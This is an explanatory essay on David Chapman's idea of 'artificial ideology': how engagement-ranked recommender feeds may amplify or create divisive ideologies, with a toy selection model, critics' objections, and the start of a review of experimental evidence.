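# David Chapman's "artificial ideology" and the call to refuse it

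## The book and its case that present AI is already dangerous

David Chapman uses "artificial ideology" to mean an ideology that recommender systems create or amplify without anyone intending it. Recommender systems are the software that chooses and orders what people see online. In *Better without AI* (2023), Chapman argues that artificial ideologies could cause societies to collapse, and he asks readers to reject them.

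According to his page *about my sites*, Chapman has an undergraduate degree in mathematics and a PhD in artificial intelligence from MIT, and he founded, managed and sold a biotech informatics company. His doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, describes Sonja, a program that uses a visual system to guide its activity and can take instructions from a human advisor as it acts. Much of his later writing is about other subjects. *Meaningness*, which he is publishing gradually on the web, deals with meaning and meaninglessness, ethics, self and society. *In the Cells of the Eggplant* is about using formal reasoning with attention to context and purpose. These concerns carry over into his AI book, where he considers the likeliest harm to be that people lose the ability to make sense of the world, and so to act in it.

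*Better without AI* appeared free on the web in 2023, and a 216-page paperback, subtitled *How to avert a moderate apocalypse... and create a future we would like*, followed on 29 December. Chapman had announced a technical companion, *Gradient Dissent*, on 1 March in the newsletter that carries *Software, meta-rationally*. Matt Arnold narrates the text for the podcast Fluidity, whose episodes come with short chapter summaries, some written in Chapman's first person. These summaries, listed in the podcast directory Chartable, outline the book. Chapman first criticizes the usual picture of a dangerous AI, then argues, under the heading "Apocalypse now", that the danger has already arrived. He goes on to practical actions and finally asks whether technological progress needs powerful AI at all.

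### What a recommender system does

A recommender system starts with a large stock of items (posts, videos, songs, products) and picks the few that a particular person will see. In a typical design, a model trained on records of past behaviour predicts how the person would respond to each candidate: whether they would click, share or reply, and how long they would watch. The name for these measured responses is engagement. The system then combines the predictions into a score,

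$$S = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots$$

where each $p$ is the predicted chance of one kind of response and each $w$ is the weight the company gives to it. The highest scores go to the top of the feed. Whatever the person does next goes into the records, and the model trains on that too.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a "like" counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A quarrelsome post about politics has an 8% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68 and is ranked above the photo. This can happen without anyone at the company preferring quarrels, because someone decided that replies were valuable.

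In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon write that the companies behind the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Twitter target clicks, time spent and the number of daily active users. They argue that companies choose these metrics because they are easy to measure and improve. Some companies train their systems directly on whether users return. A commenter on Sentinel's blog quotes a paper about the recommender of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to increase user retention. The paper reports steady gains in both retention and daily users. Training of this kind favours whatever brings a person back, which might include changing what they like.

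Attention is the target because advertisers pay for it. Advertisers ultimately want influence over buyers, but influence is hard to observe. Schneier on Security's *The Hacking of Culture and the Creation of Socio-Technical Debt* (2024) argues that Google Ads, Facebook and similar companies do business by using data about people, which is cheap to gather and easy to count, as a proxy for influence, which nobody can measure well. The same essay treats Facebook, TikTok and Instagram as cultural institutions whose design governs how symbols, stories and norms circulate. Chapman would agree. But the essay's point about data standing in for influence is a problem for anyone who thinks recommender systems have great power over minds, because a company can earn a fortune from attention without changing many opinions.

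A recommender trained on its own results can also narrow what it offers. Pluralistic (2026) relays an example from the data scientist Leek that starts with an even spread of cuisines, genres or shop types. The most common choice "gets shown more, so it gets picked more", the model predicts with more confidence that people want it, and the rarer choices are shown less. After a few rounds one option dominates, and eventually everybody chooses the same thing. Chapman, however, worries about rival camps. The loop could produce camps only if it ran separately for different groups of users, which is possible where a system personalizes its choices.

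### Between unfair treatment and extinction

Chapman places the book between AI ethics and AI safety. He describes AI ethics as being about states and powerful corporations using present AI to categorize individuals unfairly, particularly where this repeats old patterns of discrimination. AI safety is about hypothetical future systems that could cause human extinction. Chapman thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the ethics concerns as insignificant or the safety concerns as improbable. His subject is the dangers in between, which he considers more consequential than unfair categorization and more likely than extinction.

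Chapman drily uses the term "moderate apocalypse" for realistically likely disasters "up to the scale of our history's worst wars and oppressions". In the introduction, he describes outcomes that could be worse than disasters that kill a few million people.

A few others were also working in this middle ground. The notes to the audiobook episode in which Chapman (2023) says present AI is already harmful link to an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as an introduction to the literature on "recommender alignment", the problem of making recommenders serve what people actually want. Vendrov and Nixon were writing about the same systems for a forum whose readers care a good deal about extinction. Chapman's claim about the size of the harm is more distinctive.

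In the introduction, Chapman also says that writers on AI risk have produced a few dozen reasonably plausible scenarios that end badly and none that end well. He concludes that people should shut AI down unless somebody finds a specific beneficial path. A sceptic might give this count little weight, since people who study risk write down disasters, and benefits that arrive in many small steps are rarely described as scenarios. Chapman's case against recommender systems does not depend on the count, because it concerns software that people already use.

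### Danger without a mind

Many people reject the idea of AI risk because they think machines cannot have real goals or intentions. Chapman observes that removing "real" agency from a disaster scenario does not seem to remove the risk, and he does not try to prove that machines can have it. He regards agency as a nebulous notion, and the episode on it links to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have some. He thinks self-awareness and other mental features may also lie in the eye of the beholder, and so matter little to whether AI is dangerous. The summary to Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023) adds that people who watch only for human-like agency may overlook AIs that cause "agent-like harms in inhuman ways".

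Mindless AI is a term for a system that has nothing like a mind or intentions but can still have large effects on people. A recommender system, for example, computes scores and sorts by them. If angry people stay online longer, it will reliably put posts that make people angry at the top of the feed, even if nobody planned it.

This argument leaves Chapman without one common explanation of why AI would be hard to stop. In the familiar stories of AI catastrophe, much of the danger comes from an agent that foresees attempts to stop it and works against them. A sorting program does neither, so if it is hard to stop, the reason must be the people and institutions around it.

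Power is central to the book's case. The title of one episode, Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023), nearly sums up the thesis that superintelligence should frighten people "only insofar as it grants superpowers". On this view, AI is dangerous when it creates a great deal of unchecked power, and it matters little who uses that power. In an April 2024 Goodreads review of Chapman's book, Timon Ruban listed this among the ideas that resonated, and explained that a mind-like AI and an evil neighbour with the same power should worry you equally.

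Chapman argues that asking when "it" will happen is futile because nobody has a coherent description of what "it" is. He recommends instead listing specific powers that an AI might plausibly gain and protecting against each. For example, many doom scenarios have an AI break into other computers, which is easy because nearly all systems are badly insecure. Better security would take that power away from both a future AI and present-day criminals.

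By the same test, a recommender system is powerful because it decides what a great many people read and watch each day. Chapman writes that AI systems nobody understands are "already making major social and cultural decisions for us". Another Goodreads reviewer, Brigitte Gemme, took the book's main message to be that the recommenders of "Mooglebook", Chapman's composite of the big platform companies, manipulate people's thoughts and disable institutions for the benefit of shareholders. Her wording makes the process sound more deliberate than the idea of artificial ideology requires. The companies aim for advertising revenue, and on Chapman's account the ideologies are a by-product.

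### Already at war, and perhaps too late

The book makes its boldest claim in the part called "Apocalypse now", where Chapman writes that present AI systems "pose apocalyptic risks even without further technology development". The one-line summary of the chapter "At war with the machines" is that the AI apocalypse is now. This sounds less strange if one thinks about human weakness instead of machine strength, since software can keep people scrolling without outthinking them. Vendrov and Nixon begin their post by quoting the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of attention-driven products, which contrasts the moment when technology surpasses human capability with "a much earlier point where technology exceeds human vulnerabilities".

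Chapman sees two ways this could end in disaster. People may feel dazed and lost and sink into general helplessness, or they may revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive. The introduction gives some examples of the first: corporations that can't understand their own AI-guided strategies, governments that take radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, and once-respected sources that publish "mysteriously persuasive nonsense".

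In a chapter summary that Chartable reproduces, Chapman writes of AI's "proven ability to shatter societies and cultures". "Proven" is too strong for anything in the argument so far. It is well established that companies train recommenders to raise engagement. The claim that the resulting feeds change beliefs enough to threaten a society goes further, and experiments can test it.

Chapman (2023) also suggests that it may already be too late to shut down the existing systems that could destroy civilization. This could be true even if no machine resisted, because advertising pays for the feeds, and people and institutions have arranged their lives around them. Gemme speaks of applications that have become "deeply embedded into our daily lives". In a later chapter, Chapman says of present and near-future AI that "we should shut them down" rather than wait in the hope of making them safe. The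 two statements are compatible if "may" expresses real doubt, but a reader convinced that it is already too late would have little reason to attempt a shutdown.

In the later chapter, Chapman also says that most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may support it mainly to improve its corporate image and offset its obvious harms. That was a fair description of Google and Meta, but it fits less well for companies that sell access to language models, which have no content feed to defend.

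### Where artificial ideology comes in

Chapman's general argument is that a mindless system can be dangerous, that its danger depends on its power, and that some such systems are running now. The specific harm he attributes to recommender systems is artificial ideology. "Apocalypse now" argues that these systems have unintentionally created new viral ideologies, and that their corrosive influence is a major AI risk. He proposes a response in "Spurn artificial ideology", a chapter in the practical part of the book. According to the summary on Chartable, the ideologies "may cause social collapse if not tackled head-on", and Chapman tells the reader, "You can resist."

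Even if no one can switch off the recommender systems, an ideology still needs people to believe it and pass it on, so individual refusal might work where a shutdown would not. Chapman can therefore be pessimistic about control and still call on ordinary readers to act.

In the last part of the book, Chapman doubts that AI is needed to speed up science. AI's mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against his view. His argument about ideology does not depend on that doubt, because it relies only on the recommender systems already in use when he wrote.

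## How recommender systems are said to produce ideologies

Chapman describes artificial ideologies as "created unintentionally", so they would have no authors. Most ideologies that people can name began with someone who wrote a manifesto or preached and attracted followers, and historians could later argue about what that person wanted.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), people use the word "ideology" in such different ways that it may have no conceptual unity. It can mean a comprehensive worldview, a party doctrine, false beliefs that support illegitimate power, or beliefs that reinforce a group's identity. Chapman's claim is more plausible in some of these senses than in others. False beliefs that support power are a poor fit, because the platform companies profit from attention whatever people come to believe. A comprehensive worldview is hard to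 get from a stream of short posts, but beliefs that strengthen a group's identity seem much easier to produce. Some authors also locate ideology in discourse, conventions or rituals instead of in people's heads. If they are right, people could keep an ideology going by posting and marching even if many of them only half believed it.

### Selection without an author

Chapman's position is strongest as a claim about selection. A feed sorted by predicted engagement gives more viewers to whatever people click, share and answer. People who post can see the counts, so a campaigner, a comedian or somebody who enjoys being noticed will do more of what went well last time, and newcomers will imitate the accounts that look successful. The ranking therefore changes what people make as well as what they see, whereas in the example of cuisines and shop types that Pluralistic relays, only the exposure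 of each item changes.

People also copy inexactly. They reword a slogan, drop the dull qualifications, blame a different villain for the same complaint, or join two unrelated grievances. Most of these variants don't spread. But a feed can test an enormous number of them with little effort, and the ones that last will be those that are good at getting people to pass them on.

Suppose a town closes its library and two posts appear about it. One explains the budget. The other says that officials closed the library because they despise people like you, and that anyone who stays silent is on their side. The second post gives readers a reason to share it, since silence now counts as betrayal. It also draws furious replies from the officials' supporters, which count as engagement just as replies from allies do. One camp's anger therefore helps spread the other camp's posts. Two hostile ideologies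 could grow up together this way, each supplying the other with evidence.

Chapman considers databases of personal information collected through internet surveillance a main resource for harmful AI. Recommender systems need such records to predict which grievances will hold each person's attention.

Finally, people act on what they have read. They protest, boycott, harass, vote or resign. Their actions provide footage and stories for more posts. Acting also involves sacrifice, and someone who has lost a friend over a cause has a reason to keep believing in it. Chapman's argument depends heavily on this step, since beliefs that people never acted on would be unlikely to bring down a society.

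Dror Poleg, in *The Rise of Synthetic Ideology*, tells much the same story about TikTok. Its users don't have to follow anyone or say what they like, because the software infers their preferences from how they respond to the videos it shows them. Poleg contrasts TikTok with Quibi, a video app that the former Disney chairman Jeffrey Katzenberg launched in 2020 with famous directors and plenty of money. Katzenberg relied on his instinct for what people wanted, and Quibi failed at once. TikTok could instead test millions of videos on its users, and "whatever resonates wins".

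Poleg worries about how fast new ideas emerge, whatever their political direction. He says this is why China keeps TikTok out and heavily censors its domestic version, Douyin. He gives no evidence about the motives of the Chinese government, which also censored much slower media. But his point about speed doesn't depend on his claim about China.

### A small calculation

The following illustration is not Chapman's. Suppose that 10% of posts are outraged and the rest are calm, and that an outraged post draws three times the engagement of a calm one. In each round, writers copy the posts they see in proportion to engagement. If $x$ is the outraged share in one round, the share in the next is

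$$x' = \frac{3x}{3x + 1 - x}$$

The numerator is engagement with outraged posts, and the denominator is all engagement. With a starting value of 0.10, the formula gives 0.3/1.2, or 25%. The next two rounds give 50% and 75%.

The ratio of outraged to calm posts starts at 1:9 and triples every round, to 3:9, 9:9 and 27:9. Even if outraged posts drew only 10% more engagement than calm ones, they would still grow from 10% to 90% of all posts, in about 46 rounds instead of four. That is under seven weeks if people copy daily.

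Nobody in this example wants an angrier public, so the selection occurs without intent. Chapman has good reason to say that this can happen.

The calculation's assumptions favour the argument, though. It keeps outrage's advantage fixed at three. If readers tired of outrage and its advantage disappeared by the time half of all posts were outraged, the share would stop at half. The formula also assumes that every writer copies. If a fifth of writers always stayed calm, the outraged share would level off at 70%, and if more than two thirds did, outraged posts would die out.

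The formula also leaves out the hardest parts of Chapman's claim. After three rounds, three quarters of the posts express outrage, but they might be about traffic, films and the neighbours' dog. An ideology needs posts that roughly agree about who is to blame and what people should do. Perhaps each post about a villain makes later posts about the same villain more effective, because readers who already know the villain need less explanation. That is plausible, but the formula doesn't include this effect.

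The formula also gives readers no reason to believe what they see. A person may reply to a post because it is stupid. Selection for replies could even favour posts that most readers reject, which would fill the feed with an ideology that many readers criticised but few adopted.

### Amplifying an ideology or creating one

The calculation supports only the claim that feeds amplify existing ideologies, not the separate claim that they create new ones, since the outraged posts were there from the start.

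Even then, the recommender may not be responsible for all of the growth in outrage. People paid attention to quarrels long before anyone ranked posts. If outraged posts drew twice the engagement of calm ones in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, their share after three rounds would be 47%, compared with 75% in the ranked feed. The recommender would be responsible for that large difference, but outrage would grow in both feeds.

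Creation depends on inexact copying. Selection can build new things out of small changes, as it does in living organisms, if the copies are faithful enough for the changes to add up. To show that a feed had created an ideology, a researcher would need to trace the ideology back through its earlier versions and find that ranking, rather than any author, had combined its ideas. This would be difficult, and the answer would often be a matter of degree, because human authors also work mostly with old material.

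Chapman's word "created" commits him to the stronger claim. His fear of collapse doesn't really depend on it, since an old hatred that reached a vast new audience could also wreck a country. The distinction does affect what experiments can find. Moving some users to a chronological feed and seeing whether their opinions change is a reasonable way to look for amplification. But if feeds have already helped create the ideas that everybody is talking about, those users will still hear them from friends and newspapers, and the comparison will miss much of the effect.

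### How it would differ from older ideologies

Poleg's history describes new technologies spreading authored ideologies, whose ideas people had worked out over many years. In 1964, the year the compact cassette reached the United States, the Shah's government forced the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini into exile. Khomeini recorded his sermons, pilgrims carried the tapes back to Iran, and by Poleg's account 90,000 mosques were copying and distributing them while he was in France. By the time he returned in 1979, he had already won over the country. Joseph Goebbels had likewise backed cheap radio sets to spread Nazi ideology.

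Marxists, moderate clerics and French intellectuals helped Khomeini because they thought they could use him, and many of them never believed he meant what he said on the tapes. They might have recognized the warning if they had listened more carefully. An artificial ideology would have no founder with a plan, so its opponents would have no such warning and nobody to bargain with or discredit.

The lack of a single author distinguishes artificial ideology from Khomeini's movement, but less so from rumours, folk beliefs and many kinds of nationalism, which also grew without one. The remaining difference is that commercial software does the selecting, by measuring attention and adjusting what vast numbers of people see.

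Chapman's definition doesn't require an artificial ideology to be incoherent. He calls the last chapter of "Apocalypse now" "Social collapse: Apocalyptic incoherence", but "incoherence" there refers to the apocalypse. Recommender systems could produce incoherent ideologies, because posts compete one at a time and the ranking doesn't favor those that agree with earlier posts. But selection for attention could also produce a tidy doctrine, since a consistent story is easier to remember and repeat.

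### When machines write the posts as well

So far, people have written the content and software has selected it. The notes to the audiobook episode on what an AI apocalypse may look like mention "Sort by Controversial", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which software both writes and selects the content. The story is older than Chapman's book, since MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* (2019) was already discussing it in February 2019.

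In the story, a company trains a neural network to predict which Reddit posts will be controversial, because "controversy sells" (Alexander, 2021, narrated version). A programmer called Shiri tests the network on an archive of 1.7 billion comments, and it starts producing what the characters call Scissor statements, which seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others. The staff then accidentally try one on themselves, about how to build their own software. Shiri and a senior colleague, David, think it describes what the company is already doing, while the narrator and another colleague think it is garbage. In the scene that Boing Boing reprints, the four are soon fighting and ask their boss to decide.

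Boing Boing calls the story a metaphor for a political climate that engagement has shaped, and it works well as one. But it is fiction, not evidence that such statements exist, and it makes the danger look more dramatic than Chapman's account does. Shiri's network optimizes directly for controversy, while a recommender optimizes for engagement, which recipes and kittens also attract. In the story, a single sentence does the damage within minutes, whereas an artificial ideology would have to build up over many posts.

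The story is most useful for its description of how manipulation would feel from the inside. In a passage that MetaFilter quotes, the narrator is impatient with people who say "don't let it manipulate you". As the narrator describes it, somebody who has encountered a really bad Scissor statement feels that they are right and the other side is monstrous, not that they are being manipulated. If artificial ideologies work even slightly like this, a reader who wants to resist one will first have trouble noticing it.

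Poleg's term "synthetic ideology" refers to the same step, from software that chooses ideas to software that also makes them. Poleg expects machine-made content to flood social media. Most of it may be bad, but the algorithms will find the parts that appeal to people, and the resulting viral ideas "will not have a specific agenda". His undated essay probably appeared before Chapman's book, since it lists DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, among the tools of the past year. Chapman's idea is similar but broader, because an artificial ideology can also arise from posts written by people.

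Text generators would speed up selection by supplying more variants more quickly. Human attention would still limit the process, because people have to see a post before anyone can measure their responses. A company could replace some of those people with a model that predicts their responses, but the selection would only be as good as the predictions.

### Collapse, war and a deliberately absurd scenario

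Chapman writes that scenarios in which AI systems degrade critical institutions until they collapse seem "not just likely, but well under way". The book's introduction describes governments, corporations, publishers and universities that stop making sense, with university curricula becoming "bizarre and irrelevant".

Alexander's quarrelling programmers suggest how ideology could stop an institution from working. An institution can survive a lot of disagreement as long as its members accept a common way of settling it, such as a vote, an audit or a ruling from the boss. If they come to see every decision as a test of loyalty to one camp, a ruling won't settle the dispute, because the losers will take it as proof that the other camp controls the boss. A hospital or an electoral commission could become unable to do its job in this way, even if it kept its staff and its building.

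However, "well under way" is a claim about the present, and is much harder to support. Institutions also lose authority through wars, recessions and their own scandals. Chapman would need some way to separate the damage that recommenders do from the effects of these other causes.

Chapman thinks human extinction is conceivable but a moderate apocalypse is more likely. *Apocalypse now* (Chapman, 2023) explores one possible near-term path to extinction and sketches several other disasters. He thinks it wise to imagine possible harms in as much detail as we can, presumably so that people can find the points at which to prevent them.

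One early reader of the book describes a scenario in which generative models, optimized for engagement, provoke people into political activism that leads to a world war. The reader calls it a mild extrapolation from what AI could already do, and easier to prevent than another scenario in the book, where an AI rapidly improves itself and kills everyone with nanomachines. The war scenario needs fewer inventions, but it requires activism to move governments, and governments to go to war when they have strong reasons not to. Mass movements helped to cause wars in the twentieth century, usually after they had captured a state and its army, which might be difficult for a movement without leaders or a plan.

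Chapman doesn't mean all of this to sound plausible. Another reader found the second detailed scenario, in the chapter on what an AI apocalypse may look like, hard to take seriously, then learned from the next chapter that the absurdity was deliberate. The reader doesn't say whether this scenario was the war. The absurdity fits the theme, since a scenario in which everything makes sense would poorly illustrate people losing the ability to make sense of events. A later chapter summary also seems partly joking, since it describes "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences" that control our brains in a book about systems without minds.

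The joke makes it hard to think of an event that would count against the prediction. Once an absurd story is treated as a fair sample of what to expect, almost any strange turn in politics can pass as confirmation.

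## The call to refuse, and how readers answered it

Chapman's remedy for artificial ideology begins with the individual reader and is much the same as his remedy for human ideologies. The audiobook notes for "Spurn artificial ideology" point listeners to "Vaster than ideology", an essay he wrote for *Meaningness* before the AI book appeared. The podcast's episode list, *Explore every episode of Fluidity*, summarizes the essay as saying that people who discover that an ideology owns them can escape and, better still, "find a larger space". A later episode recommends the essay again, "for getting AI out of your head".

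Escape alone could just mean changing sides. Someone who tires of one camp's posts may start lingering over the other camp's jokes about it, and a recommender will soon show them more of those jokes. In a larger space, a person could presumably see what each camp gets right without needing either to be right about everything.

How a person refuses also matters. Furious replies count as engagement, so people who denounce an artificial ideology in the feed help to spread it. Chapman wants readers to confront these ideologies directly, but readers would do better to argue against them in places that don't rank posts by replies.

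A person who refuses may protect their own mind, but protecting a society would take a great many people refusing. In the earlier calculation, outrage died out only if more than two thirds of writers always stayed calm.

### The other six actions

Chapman recommends seven kinds of action in all. The other six are to end digital surveillance, mandate better cybersecurity, mistrust machine learning, fight unsafe AI, recognize that AI is probably net harmful, and give it a bad public image. Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023) lists the groups he addresses: the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organizations, funders and governments.

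Ending surveillance would address artificial ideology most directly, because it would deprive recommender systems of personal data. Chapman considers both technical and political approaches feasible. The episode notes link to privacy guides from Consumer Reports and Wirecutter, and to FBI advice to install an ad blocker. They also link to campaign pages from two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and European Digital Rights. One link is about the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Kochava, a company that sold data tracking people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship.

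But an ad blocker won't stop TikTok from recording which videos its users watch. To weaken the recommenders themselves, governments would have to limit what platforms record or how they use it.

Chapman's advice to mistrust machine learning rests on the claim that the technology is "inherently, unfixably unreliable". That claim is compatible with fearing the technology's power over whole societies, because a recommender can be wrong about most individuals and still raise average engagement across millions of them, which is what the company cares about.

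In his summary of the chapter on ideology, Chapman addresses only "you" and asks nothing of governments. That is probably wise, because a government that tried to suppress artificial ideologies would have to decide which of its citizens' beliefs were artificial, and it would be tempted to start with its critics. Limits on data collection avoid this problem because officials can enforce them without judging anyone's opinions.

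### Why Chapman distrusts ideologies

In *Meaningness*, Chapman uses "eternalism" for the mistaken idea that everything has a definite meaning, fixed by some external ordering principle. He thinks religions and political ideologies strengthen this idea and make people feel certain of things they don't understand. One of his examples is conversion to communism, after which, the writer Arthur Koestler recalled, "There is now an answer to every question". Chapman also imagines someone waiting for a bus that doesn't come until two arrive together. This usually happens because a late bus has more passengers to pick up, so it falls further behind until the next one catches up, but a committed Marxist can blame capitalist exploitation.

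People can feel that they understand something when they don't. *Meaningness* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood familiar things, such as can openers, and then to explain how those things worked. Afterward, the subjects rated their understanding much lower. Rebecca Lawson found that most people could not draw a bicycle that would work, even if they owned one.

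A person can check the drawing against a real bicycle, but has nothing similar to look at for justice or the national debt. Chapman thinks most people rely on experts who seem trustworthy because they have the same values. Friends then repeat the experts' explanations to each other and become more confident in them.

Chapman takes his practical advice from a 2013 paper by Fernbach and colleagues, who applied the same method to politics. People who tried to explain how a policy they supported would work became less confident in it, more moderate in their opinions, and less willing to donate to the cause. Explaining *why* they supported the policy had no such effect, and Chapman says other experiments usually found it made opinions more extreme. So when someone is ranting about a proposal, Chapman suggests asking "how would that part work?" and continuing to ask as the explanation gets more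 detailed.

Chapman has written elsewhere about the replication crisis, in which other scientists could not reproduce many published findings, so he has reason to be careful with a single psychology paper. His question also suits policies better than grievances. If someone posts that officials closed the library because they despise people like you, there is no proposal to explain. One could ask who voted for the closure and where the money went, but a reader who already hates the officials may not care about the answers.

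Chapman's account of older ideologies raises another difficulty. He says Catholics and communists can talk to outsiders because clever people have spent generations preparing answers to objections. Newer beliefs, such as those of UFO cults, give a strong feeling of understanding but have little substance, and he thinks this is one reason they mostly survive in closed groups. An artificial ideology would also be new and poorly worked out, yet a feed that rewards replies will keep showing it to hostile outsiders, who should be able to refute it. Chapman could answer that believers don't need good arguments if the feed gives them new outrage every morning, or if they take each attack as proof that they are right. But then the ideology would work quite differently from the ones on which he bases his general distrust.

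He also has two rather different complaints about ideology. *Meaningness* says that leaders and peoples in the wars of the twentieth century took their "rational ideologies far too seriously" and acted on flawed theories. The trouble there was too much system. In *Better without AI*, he fears that people will lose the ability to make sense of anything. Both complaints could be true, but someone who worries that the world has become incomprehensible might want more system and find a thorough ideology very attractive.

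### A small and scattered response

Few people have responded publicly to the idea of artificial ideology, most of them in a sentence or two. The early reader who described the war scenario gave one of the fuller answers and liked the proposal to treat AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, like a product containing a carcinogen. Consumer protection has a record of success, and people without the skills for theoretical AI research can work on it. But it needs an identifiable harm, and it would be much harder to show that a particular feed had damaged a country's politics than to test in a laboratory whether a substance causes cancer.

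The same reader thought Chapman too quick to dismiss alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and suspected that he did so to win over sceptics. Chapman grants that the extreme scenarios are possible in principle, but objects that nobody knows how to prevent them. The criticism still has some force, because the audiobook notes recommend work on recommender alignment, which tries to fix the systems he warns about.

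Another early reader, who praised the book warmly, moved strongly towards Chapman's view of the platforms but was still not completely convinced.

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier told his readers in June 2023 that "David Chapman is good on scary AI". The post never mentions artificial ideology, so this is hardly an endorsement of it. "Scary AI" is the title of an earlier chapter, where Chapman argues that vague fears of some future machine distract people from present dangers. Schneier had just signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but he explained that he didn't expect extinction. He thought AI posed a risk like pandemics or nuclear war, "not something to panic over", which puts him close to Chapman's middle ground. One commenter, who didn't mention Chapman, came closer to the idea of artificial ideology by suggesting that social media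 might already be unravelling civilized society.

### The objections on MetaFilter

*Moderate apocalypses* (chavenet, 2025) introduced the book to the discussion site MetaFilter in January 2025. Many of the post's 21 comments were about other things, but one commenter, klangklangston, attacked artificial ideology directly. They had found much of the book plausible until they reached a subject they knew well, where they thought Chapman was "wildly wrong".

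They first objected that Chapman has an "overly-online view of human behavior". His older writing partially answers this, since it describes friends passing on political explanations from television or the web. People who never open a feed could pick up an ideology this way. But if television and conversation spread ideologies so well, it is harder to know how much to blame recommenders. Chapman also describes the American culture war as an "unending zombie slugfest" between two countercultures of the 1960s to 1980s. These countercultures existed long before ranked feeds, so by his own account recommenders did not start that conflict.

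klangklangston also accused him of treating ideologies and political institutions as if their behaviour were predetermined, which history does not support. The charge seems unfair at the level of individuals, because Chapman tells people that they can resist. It is fairer for whole countries. Cheap radio reached many of them in the 1930s and only some became dictatorships, so a medium's effects seem to depend a good deal on the institutions it meets. Chapman would need to explain which institutions recommenders can break and which would hold.

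On neglect of probabilities, his text largely bears the critic out. He writes that a prediction of when an AI apocalypse will happen "wouldn't be useful anyway", because the possibility is reason enough to try to avert it. This works for cheap precautions. If a measure lowers the chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$, and the disaster would cost $L$, the measure is worth its own cost $c$ when

$$\Delta p \cdot L > c$$

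Better computer security costs little compared with a societal collapse, so a rough guess at $\Delta p$ is enough to decide whether it is worthwhile. Shutting down current AI would mean giving up a great deal that people value, so whether to do it depends heavily on how likely the disaster is.

People who share Chapman's worry about recommenders disagree about what these systems will cause. Lamerton, in *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, fears that they could help "anti-rational ideologies" halt cultural, intellectual or moral progress, while Chapman expects society to collapse. A society could hardly suffer both at once, and readers can't tell which to prepare for without some estimate of how likely each is.

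klangklangston's remaining objection to the forecast was that Chapman "wildly underestimates how adaptable humans are". People did learn to distrust chain letters and most television advertising. Refusing artificial ideology would be an adaptation of the same kind, so Chapman is asking people to do early what his critic expects them to do eventually. He could add that recommenders retrain on people's responses, which means that a trick that stops working will soon give way to another. A lot of damage could also happen before people caught up.

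Anonymous Function, another commenter, agreed that the wide use of AI is causing harm but complained that Chapman counts recommenders, web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills as "AI". Chapman's usage is ordinary for recommenders, at least. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) also calls them "AI-powered", and argues that they shape people's choices as well as reflecting them. Corporate behaviour is not usually called "AI", and stretching the word to include it affects the remedy, because a campaign to make "AI" unpopular might hurt a useful translation program without changing an advertising company's incentives.

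A third commenter, Molesome, asked whether the root evil was simply capitalism, since companies collect the data to sell advertising. Crooked Timber's *"The Algorithm" is the only critique of "The Algorithm" that "The Algorithm" can produce* quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver making a related point: "The Facebook algorithm doesn't exist; Facebook exists." People who talk about the algorithm are talking about decisions Facebook made. Chapman can accept most of this, because he already blames the advertising industry and wants to end its surveillance. But removing advertising might not be enough. Netflix built its business on subscriptions and still aimed for viewing time, and a state broadcaster could rank programmes by how long people watch them.

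### Is refusing ideology political?

klangklangston thought that Chapman's hostility to ideology would appeal to "a certain type of nerd" who likes to feel above politics. There is an old philosophical version of this suspicion. An essay in The Philosopher quotes Paul Ricoeur's remark that ideology is "the thought of my adversary", which the adversary fails to recognize and I see clearly. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz likewise said that the concept of ideology had itself become ideological. On this view, somebody who announces that they have escaped ideology has probably just stopped noticing their own.

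Chapman takes political positions. He wants governments to regulate machine learning and mandate security, and he sends readers to groups that lobby for privacy laws. He tells readers to ask how parts of other people's programmes would work, and his own proposal to shut down current AI deserves the same question. For instance, how would it work in a country whose government wanted to keep AI running?

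Some of his general remarks are political too. He calls it "harmful and stupid" that people feel obliged to express vehement opinions on issues they know nothing about and that don't affect their lives. The complaint about ignorance is easy to accept, but the complaint about issues that don't affect people's lives would also apply to someone protesting about a famine on another continent, and many people think they ought to care about such things.

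Refusal can favour one side even when the person refusing means to be neutral. Suppose tenants learn from a viral video that their landlord has been overcharging the whole building, and they organize. A neighbour who dismisses the campaign as a product of the feed helps the landlord. The recommender may well have shown them the video because it made people angry, but the rents are still unlawful.

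Chapman's best defence is that he objects to how people hold their beliefs, and that someone in the "larger space" can still take sides. The neighbour could join the tenants, check the rent records and admit it if the figures were wrong. Read this way, people can follow his advice without finding out whether a recommender created an ideology, which is very hard to do. But the advice would have applied just as well to communists in Koestler's day, so it offers no special protection against recommender systems.

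## What experiments show about feeds, beliefs and refusal

Researchers can separately test three parts of Chapman's claim that recommender systems create ideologies: whether ranking gives divisive posts more prominence, whether people who see those posts come to think or feel differently, and, hardest to test, whether ranking helps to form a new ideology.

### Do feeds favour divisive posts?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a single random order. Comparing the two lists for each user controls for the fact that some people choose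 to follow angry accounts.

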